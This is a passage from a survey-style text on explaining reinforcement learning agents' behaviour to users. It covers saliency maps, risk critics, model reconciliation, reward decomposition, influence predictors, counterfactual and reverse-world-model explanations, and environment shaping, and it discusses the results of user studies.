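Saliency maps add information to ordinary runs by highlighting what most affects the agent's choice. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) describes a study in which people used them to spot a flawed agent. The study used two agents that played Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. One agent was sound, but the other had overfit, meaning it had learned to rely on something peculiar to its training, in this case green dots on the screen that acted as hints. Participants watched videos of both agents, first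 without saliency maps and then with them, and judged which had the more robust strategy.

With the maps, 58.1% chose the sound agent, 25.8% chose the flawed one and 16.1% couldn't tell. The percentages imply about 31 participants. When asked what the flawed agent attended to, 67.7% named the ball after the plain videos, and the same percentage named the dots after seeing the maps. In their written answers, participants generally said they switched to the sound agent when they saw that the other attended mainly to the dots. Everyone saw the maps second, so some of the improvement may have come from watching the videos twice, but a second viewing alone is unlikely to have led so many people to mention the dots.

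Even so, about four in ten did not choose the sound agent, and this flaw was easy to expose because green dots don't matter in Breakout. By contrast, a map that highlights the opponent's paddle in Pong would not make most people suspicious.

*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) objects more broadly that people use saliency maps to tell stories about agents without testing those stories. It collects 46 claims about Atari agents that researchers based on saliency maps in 11 publications. One claim is that an agent close to completing its goal "celebrates in advance". Another, inferred from the highlights in Pong, is that the agent had overfit to its particular opponent. The researchers who made this second claim gave a reason for it but did not run an experiment.

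Tests with a frozen opponent later supported the Pong claim, but the map alone could only suggest that the opponent mattered. A user can likewise treat a highlighted object as a suggestion about what to move or remove next.

Altered images come closer to such a test. Olson and colleagues, whose work Frost and colleagues discuss, use a neural network to generate a modified version of the current game screen for which the agent would choose a different action. The viewer then compares the two screens. If the only visible difference in Pong were the position of the opponent's paddle, the viewer would have reason to suspect that the agent relies on it. However, the network may produce a screen that could never occur in the game. Frost and colleagues avoid this by moving their agent to new states with ordinary actions.

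### Mapping the risky states

HIGHLIGHTS misses the sleeping child because the robot's action values don't account for her. *xSRL* (Shefin, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) describes a debugging tool that estimates danger separately. The tool trains two critics, networks that estimate what will follow from an action if the agent sticks to its policy. One critic, Q_task, estimates future task reward. The other, Q_risk, estimates future penalties for breaking safety rules, such as by hitting a wall. The tool marks a state as safety-critical if the action the agent would choose there has a Q_risk above a threshold.

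Suppose the threshold is 0.5, and the parcel robot's short route has a Q_risk of 0.8 when the child is asleep and 0.1 when she is not. The tool would mark only the first situation, although the task values are the same in both. This works only if somebody has already included the child in the safety cost, because the tool can't find violations of a preference that nobody wrote down.

The tool presents its results as a graph that groups similar states, labels each group in English, and uses arrows to show which actions the agent takes and where they are likely to lead. The graph also shows each group's estimated reward and risk. A developer can probe the risky states by forcing the agent to take bad actions there. When Shefin and colleagues did this at a rate of 50% in a simulated navigation task, the agent's safety fell by about 72%. The developer can then add a shield, which replaces any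 action whose Q_risk is too high with one from a separate safety policy. This patches the agent without retraining it.

In a study, 270 participants each saw one of three explanations of the navigation agent: the two values for individual risky states, the graph without the values, or the graph with them. They answered questions about what the agent would do, why, and whether it would reach its goal safely. They also had to say which of two agents, one with a safety patch, was safer. The last column of the table averages over the study's three kinds of patch.

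| Explanation | Correct answers, unpatched agent | Correct answers, patched agent | Chose the safer agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values for single states | 48.1% | 68.9% | 70.0% |
| Graph alone | 60.4% | 73.7% | 84.4% |
| Graph with values | 60.4% | 77.4% | 81.1% |

The graph seems to have helped more than the values did. Adding the values did not change how well people understood unpatched agents, and slightly fewer people identified the safer agent, a difference of only three people out of 90. Participants could also have picked the safer agent from memory, because they had already watched videos in which the unpatched agent failed under attack and the patched one succeeded.

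Shefin and colleagues also checked how faithful the graphs were. With no attack, the graph correctly predicted the original agent's actions 63% of the time. For the patched agents, it was right only about a third of the time, so a developer who used it to predict their next action would usually be wrong. Participants still answered more questions correctly about those agents, perhaps because they relied mainly on whether the agent reached its goal.

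## Answering why the agent did not do what the user expected

A user who sees an agent do something odd usually has an alternative in mind. The owner of the stairs robot wants to know why it went down and around the wall instead of up. The route she expected is a counterfactual, meaning an alternative to the action, course of action or state that occurred. "To bring you your tea" is true but doesn't answer her question, because the robot could have brought the tea by either route. A useful answer would tell her about a difference between the two routes that she didn't already know about.

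### The smallest set of facts

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) turned this idea into a method for robots that plan. Such a robot has an explicit model of its task, which lists the starting situation, the goal, and each action's requirements, effects and penalty. The robot searches for the sequence of actions that reaches the goal with the lowest total penalty. The user's idea of this model may be wrong or incomplete, so the plan the robot finds may look wasteful to her. An explanation is a set of corrections to her model that makes the robot's plan look better in it. The researchers call this model reconciliation.

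Let C(π, M) be the cost of plan π in model M, and let C*(M) be the cost of the cheapest plan in that model. The robot's plan is the cheapest in its own model but not in the user's model, M_H. A complete explanation turns M_H into a corrected model, M̂, in which

$$C(\pi,\hat{M}) = C^{*}(\hat{M})$$

so the user can no longer think of a better plan. The shortest explanation that achieves this is called minimally complete. Software finds it by starting from the user's model and trying out corrections. Every correction has to agree with the robot's model, so the software can't make the plan look sensible by inventing a convenient fact.

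The researchers' example is Fetch, a robot that has to tuck in its arm and crouch before it moves, because otherwise it may topple over. A user asks it to take a block to another place. She expects it to pick up the block, move and put the block down, but the robot also tucks in its arm before moving. Her model lacks three facts:

- Moving requires the arm to be tucked in.
- Moving requires the robot to be crouching.
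- Tucking in the arm also makes the robot crouch.

Telling the user that moving requires a tucked arm is enough, because she would then come up with the same four-step plan herself. If she heard only that moving requires crouching, the robot's plan would make even less sense to her. She thinks the robot stays standing when it tucks its arm, so she would expect the plan to fail.

A minimal explanation can also fail when the user learns more. Suppose she knows about the tucked arm and later learns that the robot has to crouch. If she still doesn't know that tucking makes it crouch, she will wonder why it skipped a step. Mentioning this effect at the start would have prevented the confusion. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation monotonic if learning the remaining facts can't invalidate it, but such explanations have to be more detailed.

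The method assumes that the software knows the user's model and that the user can work out the best plan as well as the robot can. Neither assumption is likely to be true in someone's home. A "why not?" question at least shows that a particular alternative looked better to the user.

*The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) points out that there can be several smallest explanations, and that users value them differently even if they are equivalent in theory. The choice between them matters to someone who wants to change the agent's behaviour. Suppose the stairs robot loses 1 for passing the stairs and 1 for crossing a rug beside them. Without these penalties, going up would be worth 8.1 and going down 7.29. Either penalty alone lowers the value of going up to 7.1, so either one is enough to explain the detour. But if the owner hears only about the stairs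 and blocks them off, the robot will still go down because of the rug, so she needs to know about both penalties to correct it.

### When the answer confirms the objection

After hearing the answer, the user can stop being surprised by what the agent did and still object to it. But if the parcel robot took the long way because the child was home ill and asleep, learning this would end both her surprise and her objection.

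With the parcel robot whose reward omits the child, by contrast, the user doesn't know that passing the child does not lower the robot's reward. When she learns this, she can see why the robot takes the short route. The explanation is complete by the definition above, and she can predict what the robot will do tomorrow. But the short route is still worse for her, and she now has a better reason to object because she knows that the robot was not responding to something she had missed.

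Model reconciliation can cover both cases. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) notes that preferences and optimisation criteria can be treated as part of the model. However, a complete explanation requires only that the plan look optimal in the user's model of the robot, so the definition doesn't separate the two cases. A designer who counted every complete explanation as a success would include the one about the sleeping child, even though the robot will keep passing her door.

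The user can tell the cases apart by asking herself which route she would choose, given what she now knows. If she would choose the robot's route, her mental model was wrong. If she would still choose the other route, she and the robot have different objectives. Chakraborti and colleagues mention that a user may respond to an explanation by negotiating, for instance to get the robot's model changed, but their algorithms only correct the user's model.

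A planning robot has a list of facts that software can select an answer from. A reinforcement learning agent usually has only a neural network, so researchers first have to recover the reasons for its choices. One way is to track the different rewards the agent learned from.

### Reward bars and saliency maps

Reward decomposition gives the agent a separate Q-value for each named part of the reward, and these values can be used to explain why the agent did not do what the user expected. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested whether people without AI training could use this decomposition. They built a strategy game in which the agent controls a tank surrounded by four objects and must attack one each turn. The agent gains points for damaging or destroying enemies and loses points for harm to itself or its friends. After destroying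 an object, it moves to a new map with its remaining health.

The agent learned six Q-values for each possible attack, such as one for destroying enemy forts and one for damaging friendly forts. The researchers displayed these as bars so viewers could compare the agent's predicted gains and losses for each target. They also made saliency maps showing which objects each bar depended on. Software made each map by altering one property of an object, such as turning a friend into an enemy or changing its health by 30%, and measuring how much the Q-value changed.

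The participants were 124 university students who had never taken an AI course and were not studying computer science. One group saw the bars, another the maps, another both, and a control group neither. For each of the same 14 decisions, all participants predicted which object the agent would attack and gave their reasons, then saw what it did along with their group's explanation, if any. At the end, they described how the agent made its decisions. The researchers gave each description 25% for each of four basic ideas it included, such as that the agent tries to maximise its score. They added a little for subtler points and deducted a little for errors.

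People who saw both explanations scored significantly higher than the control group (p = 0.005, meaning a difference this large would be very unlikely if the explanations had no effect). Neither explanation alone significantly improved scores over the control group. The evidence is somewhat stronger for the bars than for the maps. The difference between everyone who saw bars and everyone who did not was significant (p = 0.012), but the same comparison for maps was not significant at the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.086).

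The bars also helped some people find a flaw that was hard to see in the agent's behaviour. The researchers had trained the agent with SARSA, which updates its estimates using the action the agent will take in the next state, even if that action is random. Q-learning is similar but uses the best action available there. During training, the agent sometimes attacked its friends at random, so its Q-values came to include an expected penalty for doing so in future. After training, it no longer acted at random and seemed to attack friends only when it had no other option, but its Q-values still included the penalty. The researchers call this the agent's "paranoia".

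Only eight of the 124 participants noticed the paranoia, and all eight had seen the bars. One wrote that the agent "appears to be afraid of what might happen" if a map contained only friendly forts. Still, a person who sees only the agent's actions has little chance of finding an error in its values. The maps seem to have helped people notice that the agent behaved differently when it was close to death. Of the 15 people who mentioned this, ten had seen the maps.

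The explanations were less helpful for predicting the agent's next action. Accuracy varied greatly between decisions, and no group improved during the session. On three of the decisions, people with both explanations did worst and the control group did best. In one of these, the agent attacked the enemy with the lowest health, which is a natural guess for someone who has seen no explanation. Some people with both explanations predicted wrongly after trying to consider everything they had seen. On another decision, everyone who had seen only the bars was wrong, apparently because they underestimated how much the agent's own health mattered. *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) likewise found that saliency maps of objects helped people predict a Pacman agent no better than plain screenshots did.

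*Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020), a longer report on the same experiment, also includes a measure of mental effort. Participants' answers to the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire about demands such as mental effort, time pressure and frustration, showed that the combined explanation was disproportionately demanding. It also added more time at every decision than the sum of what bars and maps each added alone. Participants who saw both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined.

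The combination that gave people the best understanding was therefore also the hardest to use. Participants had eight minutes for most decisions, far longer than most people would want to spend on a robot's choice of route. An explanation that answers a specific question might take less effort to follow, because the user only needs to compare what the agent did with what she expected.

### Influence predictors

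Alabdulkarim and colleagues designed Experiential Explanations to answer such a question in a sentence or two. Their method trains separate networks, called influence predictors, alongside the agent, one for each source of reward. Unlike reward decomposition, it does not change how the agent learns. The stairs robot would have one predictor for the goal and one for the stairs.

Each influence predictor learns from the agent's own experience but receives reward from only one source, c. Its estimates follow a modified version of the Bellman equation, the rule that relates the value of one step to the value of the next:

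$$U_c(s_t,a_t) = \lvert r^{c}_{t+1}\rvert + \gamma \max_{a'} U_c(s_{t+1},a')$$

Here r^c is the reward from source c, and rewards from all other sources count as 0. The predictor learns much as a Q-learning agent would, but it drops the minus sign from penalties and never chooses the agent's actions.

If the predictor for the stairs kept the minus sign, the "max" in the equation would select whichever action avoids the stairs, so the best value would be 0 almost everywhere and would not show where the stairs are. Without the minus sign, the "max" selects the quickest way to the stairs, and the value rises as the robot gets closer to them.

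Suppose the penalty has size 1 and the predictor's discount factor is 0.5. One step from the hazard, the influence is 1, because the agent could incur the whole penalty on its next step. Two steps away, it is 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and it halves with each further step. The table compares a short route that passes beside the hazard with a longer one that stays farther away.

| Route | Steps from the hazard | Influence at each point | Mean influence |
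|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 2, 1, 2 | 0.5, 1, 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Long | 4, 4, 4, 5, 5 | 0.125, 0.125, 0.125, 0.0625, 0.0625 | 0.10 |

In their first experiment, Alabdulkarim and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.5 for the predictors but 0.99 for the agent. If the predictor in this example also had a discount factor of 0.99, the means would be 0.99 and 0.97, and the two routes would look almost equally risky.

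When the user asks a question, the software produces an answer in five steps:

1. The user names the action she expected, such as going up.
2. The software simulates the route that the agent would take from its present position.
3. It simulates a second route, on which it makes the agent go up and then lets the agent's policy finish the run.
4. It calculates the mean influence of each source of reward along both routes.
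5. It leaves out any source with a similar influence on both routes and puts the remaining differences into a sentence template.

The stairs robot's explanation reads, "If I go up, I fear falling down the stairs; going down feels safer." The designer supplies the wording in advance by attaching a short description, such as "fall down stairs", to each reward. "Fear" here means only a higher mean influence. Still, the owner learns that going up would take the robot close to something its reward penalises, and she may think of blocking off the stairs.

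The sentence can be misleading even if the calculation is correct. Suppose the robot's route and the user's suggested route both pass the hazard at distances of 2, 1 and 2, but the robot's route then continues for ten more steps, so far away that the hazard's influence is nearly 0. The mean influence is about 2/13 = 0.15 on the robot's route and 2/3 = 0.67 on the suggested route. The robot would appear to prefer a safer route, although both bring it equally close to the hazard.

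The software may also simulate a route that the user didn't have in mind. If the software makes the robot take only one step up, the robot's policy may then send it back down. The user can avoid this by specifying several actions or the whole route. In either case, the software needs a simulator, or a model of the environment accurate enough to predict what would happen.

A more basic problem is that an agent can be close to a penalty without expecting to receive it. A robot that never slips loses nothing by walking beside the stairs, but the influence there would still be 1. If the robot went down for another reason, such as a shorter route, the explanation would still mention the stairs if the difference in influence were large enough.

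For someone looking for misaligned behaviour, the most important limit is that there are predictors only for sources of reward that the designer has named. If the parcel robot's reward omits the child, its answer can't include the child. The user might infer that the robot doesn't account for the child, but the software also leaves out sources that influence both routes similarly. A list of all the sources would let the user tell which explanation was right. It would not have helped much with Pong, where the reward comes only from winning and losing points, because a predictor for points would not show whether the agent was following the ball or the opponent's paddle.

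### Testing the answers in a small grid

Alabdulkarim and colleagues first tested the method in a gridworld. The agent receives a reward for reaching a green square, with a larger reward if it gets there quickly, and a penalty of 1 for stepping on a dangerous object. One predictor covers the green square and the other covers the dangerous objects.

To check how faithful the predictors were, the researchers subtracted the influence of the dangerous objects from that of the goal and picked the action with the highest result. This matched the agent's action 72% of the time. A classifier trained to predict the action from the same influences was right 76% of the time. So in about a quarter of cases, the influences predicted a different action from the one they were supposed to explain.

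The match was closer in more important states. It rose to 83% in states where the influence was above 0.1, which made up at least a fifth of the grid, and to more than 90% at higher thresholds. The researchers suggest that the agent visits less important states less often, so both it and the predictors have less experience of them to learn from. If that is right, users should be more cautious about an answer when the agent is somewhere unfamiliar, which is also where a wrong goal may first become apparent.

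Eighty-one people recruited online then predicted whether the agent would go up or down in three different rooms. The rooms contained coloured shapes, and participants didn't know which ones were dangerous. In the first room, the software set which shapes were dangerous after each person's prediction to make it wrong, so everyone started with a mistake to correct. The same shapes stayed dangerous in the other two rooms.

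After each prediction, participants saw what the agent did. One group saw nothing else. The others also received an experiential explanation, the average Q-values of the two routes, or a heatmap showing the agent's value for each square.

| Explanation | Right in second room | Right in third room | Right in both | Found the explanation useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiential | 90.5% | 95.2% | 85.7% | 81.0% |
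| Q-values | 81.0% | 81.0% | 66.7% | 47.6% |
| Heatmap | 78.9% | 78.9% | 63.2% | 31.6% |
| None | 75.0% | 70.0% | 55.0% | – |

The experiential explanations did best, but only their advantage over no explanation was statistically significant. The groups were small, and judging by the percentages, only four more people were right in both rooms with experiential explanations (18 of 21) than with Q-values (14 of 21).

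Participants also explained their predictions, and their reasons suggest why the sentences helped. Among those given experiential explanations, 71% used the kind of information they had been given, such as which objects were dangerous, compared with 28% of those given Q-values and 21% of those given heatmaps. Many people in the last two groups relied instead on what they had seen the agent do before.

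It is hard to tell how much of the benefit came from the influence predictors. The experiential explanations identified the dangerous objects, which was the main thing participants needed to know, while the Q-values and heatmaps did not. A simple sentence such as "The agent loses points for stepping on blue squares" might have worked just as well, but no group in the study received one.

Experiential explanations also had the highest average rating for everything except trust. Participants rated them significantly easier to understand than both the Q-values and the heatmaps. For trust, participants rated whether the explanations let them judge when to trust the agent, which is probably the rating that matters most for detecting misaligned behaviour. But the agent in this study was doing what its designers intended, so the study could not show whether the explanations would have led people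 to distrust a misaligned agent.

### Testing them in a larger game

The 2025 journal version of the paper adds a study with 96 people. Alabdulkarim and colleagues used Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft, in which a player gathers materials, makes tools and tries to stay alive. They trained an agent to dig for a diamond. They rewarded it for steps along the way, such as collecting wood and making a pickaxe, and penalised it for making weapons or killing. This setup required 15 influence predictors.

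Averaging 15 influences over a whole game would produce a very long answer, so the software focuses on what happens soon after the choice. It simulates both options, looks at each until five steps after the action is complete, and names the strongest influences. In one example, the agent, called Jade, collects wood from a sparse forest. According to the explanation, this led Jade to prioritise building a table, making a stone pickaxe and getting stone, whereas in the dense forest she would have had to think about her health and avoiding zombies.

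The researchers changed the pictures, for instance turning trees into rocks and zombies into ducks, so that people would learn from the explanations and not from their knowledge of Minecraft. Participants first predicted which of two options the agent would choose. They then saw the correct answer, either alone, with an experiential explanation, or with the agent's values for the two options, such as 6.99 and 5.59. Finally, they predicted a later decision.

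| Explanation | Right before the explanation | Right afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Experiential | 40.6% | 71.9% |
| Agent's values | 28.1% | 28.1% |
| None | 37.5% | 34.4% |

This time, the experiential explanations did significantly better than both alternatives. Participants also ranked the influences on each option by how important they were to the agent. The average squared error was 1.19 with experiential explanations, 3.09 with the agent's values and 3.63 with no explanation.

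These results are stronger than those from the small grid, but the tasks were also closer to the content of the explanations. Someone who has just read what the agent will prioritise next has a large advantage when asked what it will do next or to rank those same priorities. The researchers point out that only 42.7% of answers in the experiential group relied on the explanation alone. This shows that people also used their own ideas, but they may not have needed to. A harder test would use a situation the explanation did not cover.

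In Crafter, the combined predictors identified the agent's action about 73% of the time, similar to the rate in the small grid. Their combined value for each state differed from the agent's own estimate by an average of only 3.13% over nine runs.

The 73% is a better guide than the small error to whether the user got the right reason. The predictors learned from the same experience as the agent, with the same algorithm and discount factor, so one would expect their total to be close to the agent's value. The total could also be accurate while some of its parts, which make up the explanation, were wrong. The diamond is worth 50 and no other achievement is worth more than 1, so an error in the influence of zombies, for example, might barely affect the total.

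Some participants invented stories to fill gaps in the explanations. One guessed that the grey ducks were "evil robot ducks", which was close, as they were zombies in disguise. Others wanted to know more about the rules of the game or what the agent was trying to achieve. One person answered every question correctly but still did not know the agent's goal, and said that its motivation "doesn't make sense to me". That participant could predict the agent's actions but had no way to judge whether they were right.

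## Finding and making the change in the environment that changes the behaviour

Someone who can't retrain a policy may still be able to change the states it responds to. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) mentions, for example, that Amazon improved the performance of its warehouse robots by covering skylights to reduce glare and repositioning air-conditioning units to blow out to the side. Somebody first had to work out that glare was a problem. The owner of a household robot likewise needs to know what to change in her home so that the robot does what she wants.

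Sometimes nothing the user controls would change the behaviour. In *From Facts to Foils* (2025), 17 people compared two kinds of explanation for a smart home's confusing behaviour. Causal explanations gave the reason for it, and counterfactual ones described what would have had to be different. In one scene, the counterfactual explanation identified a specific change that would resolve the situation. In another, the user could not change any of the relevant conditions, and the two explanations differed only in their wording.

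### Searching for the smallest change

If a short list of facts can describe the agent's world, software can find the change by trying alternatives. Elashkin and Grumberg (2025), in *STACHE*, use the example of a taxi in a small grid. Each state consists of the taxi's two coordinates, the passenger's location and the destination. The researchers measure how far apart two states are with

$$d(s,s')=\sum_{j\in \text{numbers}}\lvert x_j-x'_j\rvert+\sum_{j\in \text{categories}}\mathbb{1}[x_j\neq x'_j]$$

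A change to a number, such as a coordinate, counts by its size, and any change to a category, such as an object's colour, counts as 1. The software starts from the present state and works outwards, making changes of one unit at a time. It runs the agent's real policy on each new state, so it can't be wrong about which action the agent would choose. The nearest states in which the agent would act differently are the minimal counterfactuals. The connected group of states around the present one in which the agent would act the same is the robustness region.

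When the taxi was at the stop where its passenger was waiting, the fully trained agent chose to pick the passenger up. The robustness region had three states, which differed only in the destination. Moving the taxi by one square or putting the passenger at another stop changed the action. When the taxi was on its way to a passenger, the agent drove south in a region of 125 states. But moving the taxi to one of the neighbouring squares still changed the action, so a large region does not mean the nearest change is far away.

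A very small region can be a warning that a change that works for the user could easily stop working when something else moves slightly. In another grid, an agent that had to reach a goal square moved forward from one position, but the region had only two states, so almost any change to the agent's position or direction made it turn instead.

The smallest change may also be useless to the owner. In these examples it is often a change in the agent's own position, and she can't keep moving the robot by hand. Some of the states may be impossible to reach. Saulières describes an algorithm, RACCER, that addresses this by searching for a sequence of actions leading to a state where the agent would probably do what the user wanted, but it needs information about how the environment responds to each action. A change that makes the stairs robot's next action "up" also doesn't guarantee that the robot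 will keep going up.

Elashkin and Grumberg tested their method on two simple grid tasks and did not test it with users. According to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026), researchers have applied counterfactual explanations of reinforcement learning only in simplified environments such as gridworlds and Atari games. The search also needs someone to list the facts that make up a state. If the agent sees only an image, changing one pixel at a time is unlikely to produce anything a user would recognise.

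### A model that runs backwards

Singh and colleagues generate a picture instead. Their agent uses DreamerV3, a framework in which an agent learns a world model of its environment and then practises inside it. The world model predicts forwards in time, estimating Pr(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t), the probability of each possible next state given the current state and an action.

Suppose the robot in the researchers' pallet example drives past a red pallet that the user wanted it to lift. Given the present scene and the action "lift", the forward model can predict a scene in which the robot is holding the pallet, but the user could have imagined that. She wants to know what the scene would have had to look like *before* the lift for the robot to choose it. The forward model can't provide this because it predicts only what happens after an action.

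The researchers therefore added a reverse world model, which estimates Pr(s_t | s_{t+1}, a_t), the probability of each possible earlier state given the later state and the action between them. The software produces an explanation in four steps:

1. The user names the action she wanted.
2. The forward model predicts the state that would have followed.
3. The reverse model takes this state and the action and predicts the state before it.
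4. The software turns the prediction into an image, which the user compares with what was there.

The reverse model learns from the same experience as the forward model. DreamerV3 stores past images and actions in a replay buffer and draws short sequences from it for training. For the reverse model, the researchers removed the rewards and the information about whether the episode continued, then reversed each sequence. They also shifted the actions so that each image was paired with the action that had led to it.

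Suppose a stored sequence is image 1, "right", image 2, "lift", image 3. The forward model learns to predict image 3 from image 2 and "lift". The reverse model learns to predict image 2 from image 3 and "lift", and then image 1 from image 2 and "right". Training adjusts the reverse model to reduce the difference between each image it produces and the stored one.

None of this involves asking the policy what it would do in the predicted state. The policy does affect the result indirectly, because it produced the training data. By Bayes' rule, the probabilities in that data satisfy

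$$\Pr(s_t\mid s_{t+1},a_t)\;\propto\; d(s_t)\,\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,\Pr(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

where d(s_t) is how often the state occurred and π(a_t | s_t) is how often the agent took that action there. The forward model supplies only the last of the three factors. Suppose the robot came across 100 blue pallets in training and lifted 95, and came across 100 red ones and lifted 5. If all we know is that it has just lifted a pallet, there is a 95% chance that the pallet was blue. A good reverse model would therefore tend to show the user a blue pallet.

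The forward model started from a scene with a red pallet, so if it is accurate, it predicts a robot holding a red pallet. An accurate reverse model would then return a scene with a red pallet, which is where the user started. The method therefore seems to depend on the models replacing unfamiliar details with familiar ones. Singh and colleagues say that the reverse model's predictions stay within the range of what the agent saw in training, which they regard as an advantage because the picture then reflects what the agent "expects". But this also suggests that the method will work best for agents with narrow experience. If a robot had lifted plenty of pallets in both colours, the reverse model might return an accurate picture that didn't help explain the robot's behaviour.

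### The coffee study

The researchers tested these pictures on 70 people recruited online. For this, they trained four agents to make coffee in the kitchen game, each in a single fixed layout, then changed the layout and recorded what went wrong. The recipes used odd ingredients, such as lava and milk straight from a cow, so that participants couldn't rely on what they knew about coffee.

All participants watched a video of each agent and saw four snapshots from it, one from the moment the agent left the best route and three from random moments. With each snapshot, 37 participants also saw a generated picture of what the agent would have needed to see to choose the right action. The other 33 had only the video and the snapshots. Both groups then had to pick the right cause from the 16 combinations of object and verb phrase.

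| What the researchers did to the kitchen | Right with generated pictures | Right without them |
|---|---|---|
| Removed a non-essential object | 27.0% | 3.0% |
| Moved an essential object | 86.5% | 33.3% |
| Obstructed an essential object | 62.2% | 27.3% |
| Removed an essential object | 83.8% | 42.4% |
| All four | 64.9% | 26.5% |

The differences are large, and each is statistically significant. The pictures did not slow participants down. They took an average of 3.55 minutes per scenario with the pictures and 3.68 without. They also reported a lower workload with the pictures, which is encouraging given how demanding people found the combination of reward bars and saliency maps in Anderson and colleagues' experiment.

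The first row is the most relevant to misaligned behaviour. If an agent goes wrong when a non-essential object disappears, it must have been relying on something that shouldn't matter, as the Pong agents relied on their opponent's paddle. The pictures helped here too, but only 10 of the 37 people who had them found the cause. People probably look for a missing ingredient first, and a picture doesn't show which of its details matter.

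Participants given the pictures were also more satisfied and reported more trust, but satisfaction is weak evidence that an explanation is good. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) compared useful explanations with empty ones that only looked like explanations. People who received the useful ones scored higher on a puzzle, but the two groups did not differ significantly in satisfaction.

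The trust result is harder to interpret. The participants had just watched the agents fail to make coffee four times, so trusting the agents more would be a mistake. But the questionnaire also asked whether they were wary of "the tool", and some of them may have been thinking of the error reports, which deserved some trust because they led to more right answers. To find out whether trust was justified, researchers would have to ask about the agent and the explanation separately, and include an agent that worked.

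The researchers intentionally overfitted the agents because they needed agents that would fail in a simple environment. None of the agents had been trained with objects moved, blocked or removed, so the kitchen each one "expected" was roughly the original kitchen. A photograph of that kitchen, which neither group had, might have helped participants just as much.

Participants also only named the change, without repairing anything. A repair would probably have worked for these agents, since putting the object back restores the exact layout they were trained on. Most users have no original layout to restore. The owner of the stairs robot, for example, wants it to take a route it has never taken in her house, so she has to make a change that the robot may never have seen. Singh and colleagues say that users can steer an agent this way if its policy is robust, but their experiment needed agents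 without robust policies. They describe deliberate changes to the environment as a possibility but did not study them directly.

There is some evidence that people can work out a remedy from a cause. Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, tested explanations of why a simulated robot had stopped while moving objects from a dining table to a kitchen counter. Participants without technical training had to identify both the cause and a solution. Some learned only that the robot could not find the object. Others also learned that the object was hidden from view, what the robot had last done successfully, or both, and those who learned both did best. In a second study, software-generated explanations for an unfamiliar office worked as well as handwritten ones.

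The explanation "The object is hidden from view" makes the solution almost obvious, though, and the researchers chose failures that they expected users to understand. The robot had also stopped, so everyone could see that something was wrong and would see whether it started again. When a robot finishes its task in an unwelcome way, its owner has no such sign that something is wrong or that a change has fixed it.

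### Choosing a change worth making

Saisubramanian and colleagues have studied how to choose a change to the environment once someone knows what the agent does. They call this environment shaping and introduce it with a robot that has to push a box across a room as quickly as possible. The shortest path crosses a rug, which isn't in the robot's model of the task, so the robot makes the rug dirty. The researchers call the dirt a negative side effect, meaning an undesired effect that the agent's model doesn't include.

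The method involves an actor, which is the agent, and a designer, who is typically the person using it and not the person who built it. They share a map of the environment and work in rounds:

1. The actor computes the best policy for its own task on the present map and provides some sample runs.
2. The designer infers the policy from these runs and estimates how much harm the side effects do.
3. If the harm exceeds what the designer is willing to tolerate, the designer selects the most useful change and marks it on the map.
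4. The actor computes a new policy for the altered map. If it can no longer do its task well enough, or the side effects are no smaller, the designer drops the change and tries another.

The usefulness of a change ω is the harm it prevents minus what it costs:

$$U(\omega)=R_N(\pi,E)-R_N(\pi,E_\omega)-C(\omega)$$

Here R_N is the penalty for side effects, E is the present environment and E_ω is the environment after the change. In one experiment, pushing the box over the rug carried a penalty of 5, removing the rug cost 0.4 per unit of area, and covering it with a protective sheet cost 0.2. Suppose the robot crosses three squares of a ten-square rug, with a penalty of 5 for each. Removing the rug would avoid a penalty of 15 at a cost of 4, so its usefulness is 11. The sheet would avoid the same penalty at a cost of 2, so its usefulness is 13, and the designer would choose it.

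"Well enough" depends on an allowance called slack. If the best route normally takes 20 steps and the slack is 25%, fencing off the rug is acceptable as long as the way around it takes no more than 25 steps.

The researchers call a change policy-preserving if it leaves the actor's policy unchanged. In this experiment, the box robot's only inputs were its position and whether it was pushing the box, so it could not detect a rug or a sheet. With a sheet over the rug, the robot would push the box along the same path as before, and the rug would stay clean. The user doesn't have to guess how the agent will respond to such a change. The change can also work when teaching the agent fails. The researchers compared shaping with teaching the robot through a person's approval or disapproval of its actions, and the robot could not learn to avoid a rug that was missing from its inputs.

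In simulations of the box robot, the designer could choose from 24 changes, and the robot had no slack. After observing at most five runs, the designer found a policy-preserving change that prevented the side effects. Considering only three dissimilar changes worked about as well as considering all 24 and halved the number of changes the designer had to try.

In the second simulation, a car drove fast over potholes, which gave its passenger a bumpy ride or damaged the car. The designer could fill potholes, at a cost of 2 each, or lower the speed limit, at a cost of 0.5 for each pothole in the area. A lower limit slows the car down, so the researchers allowed a slack of 25%. When the designer could try every change, ten observed runs were enough to avoid the side effects entirely. With only four dissimilar changes to choose from, the designer reduced the side effects but never eliminated them.

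A real user would have a harder job than these simulated designers, who had a list of possible changes, the cost of each and a numerical measure of the harm. Saisubramanian and colleagues acknowledge that the designer also needs some insight into the agent to predict its policy from a few runs. An explanation could help here. A picture from a reverse world model might suggest a change to add to the list, and calculating its costs and benefits could then show whether it was worth making.

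Users would also have to be willing to change the environment. In *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (2021), Saisubramanian and colleagues surveyed people about this, with 180 valid responses for each of two domains, and concluded that people are generally willing to make minor changes. But saying in a survey that you would cover the rug is easier than covering it every time the robot moves a box. The method is also meant only for side effects that are undesirable but not catastrophic.

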